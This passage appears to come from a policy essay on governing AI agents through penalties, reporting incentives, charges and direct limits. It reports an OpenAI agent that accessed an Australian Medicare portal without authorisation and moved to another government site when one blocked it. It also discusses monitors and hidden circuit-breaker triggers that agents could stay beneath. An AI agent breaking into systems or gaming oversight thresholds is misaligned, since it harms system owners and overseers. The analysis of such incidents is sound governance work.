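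| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency's public address for security tips |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government had made it public by 24 September, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

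OpenAI's incentives mattered most. It had built the agent, was running it and could have restricted its access to the internet, so there was no need to divide the blame between a developer and an owner. It could also afford to pay damages. But ordinary damages might have been small, since the agent doesn't seem to have taken any patients' data, and they could easily have been less than the cost of better containment. The same behaviour might have done far more harm elsewhere, so a penalty would have to reflect the risk the company took as well as the harm that followed, as a fine for dangerous driving does.

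Penalties also affect whether a company reports what it finds. Suppose outsiders discover 10% of unreported breaches, and the fine for each is $10 million. Silence then costs a company $1 million on average, so it won't report a breach if the fine for a reported one is $4 million. The regulator has to cut the fine for reported breaches to $1 million or raise the fine for concealed ones to $40 million. A company that never checks its agents' records still has nothing to report. OpenAI found this breach only by looking back over billions of runs, so a rule would also have to require such checks.

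The agency was also partly responsible, because its server had a weakness that anyone could have exploited. If OpenAI had to pay for every consequence, the agency would have less reason to fix its own systems. But fining a public agency is a poor remedy, because taxpayers would pay the fine.

There were also failures that no payment scheme could address. The agent was not trading with the portal, so escrow, reputation scores and marketplace bans did not apply. Nothing suggests that it considered how a break-in might harm OpenAI, and when one government website blocked it, it moved on to another. A warning sat unread in a public inbox, and fixing that required a better channel rather than a higher price. Once the agent had read the files, no payment could undo that.

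Australia has chosen more direct measures. It will set up an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Prices or prohibitions

Some collective failures are easier to fix with a price than with a ban. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco when competing reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner. Every agent has done its job, so it would be hard to hold any one owner liable.

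Suppose an unused table costs a restaurant $40, and a spare booking is worth $5 to most users. A $40 charge for not turning up would end most spare bookings. Someone with uncertain plans who values a spare booking at $60 could still make one and pay the charge if necessary, but a limit of one booking per person would stop them. The charge also doesn't require a regulator to decide whose reasons for a spare booking are good enough.

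This works because the restaurant knows what an empty table costs. If a regulator knows much less about the harm, a charge can fail badly. Suppose one owner would gain 10 from letting its agent take an unsafe shortcut and another would gain 100. If the harm is 30, a charge of 30 stops the first owner and rightly lets the second go ahead. But if the regulator sets the charge at 50 and the true harm is 1,000, the second owner still goes ahead, causing a net loss of 900 that a ban would have prevented.

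Direct limits also take effect sooner. A court may need years to impose a fine, while an agent can act thousands of times in a minute. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest caps on how much an agent can do or spend, human approval for large purchases, and "circuit breakers" that slow or halt trading when something looks wrong. The exact triggers should be kept secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below them.

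Restrictions also burden honest traders. Suppose an automated monitor checks a million transactions a day, ten of which are fraudulent. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will freeze about 1,000 honest transactions to stop nine bad ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a second automated system sort the flagged cases and send only the hardest to people, but honest traders would still have to wait.

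The strictest rule that Tomašev and colleagues discuss would make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. This rule would make punishment easier, since a regulator could exclude an offender by cancelling its registration. It would also give whoever controls the register the power to shut out competitors.

A restriction still needs someone with a reason to enforce it. OpenAI could have limited its agent's internet access before June 2026 without any new law. The company that runs an agent usually has to build, pay for and maintain the controls on it. Unless someone else can inspect those controls, the company's main reason to do that work properly is what it would lose if the controls failed.
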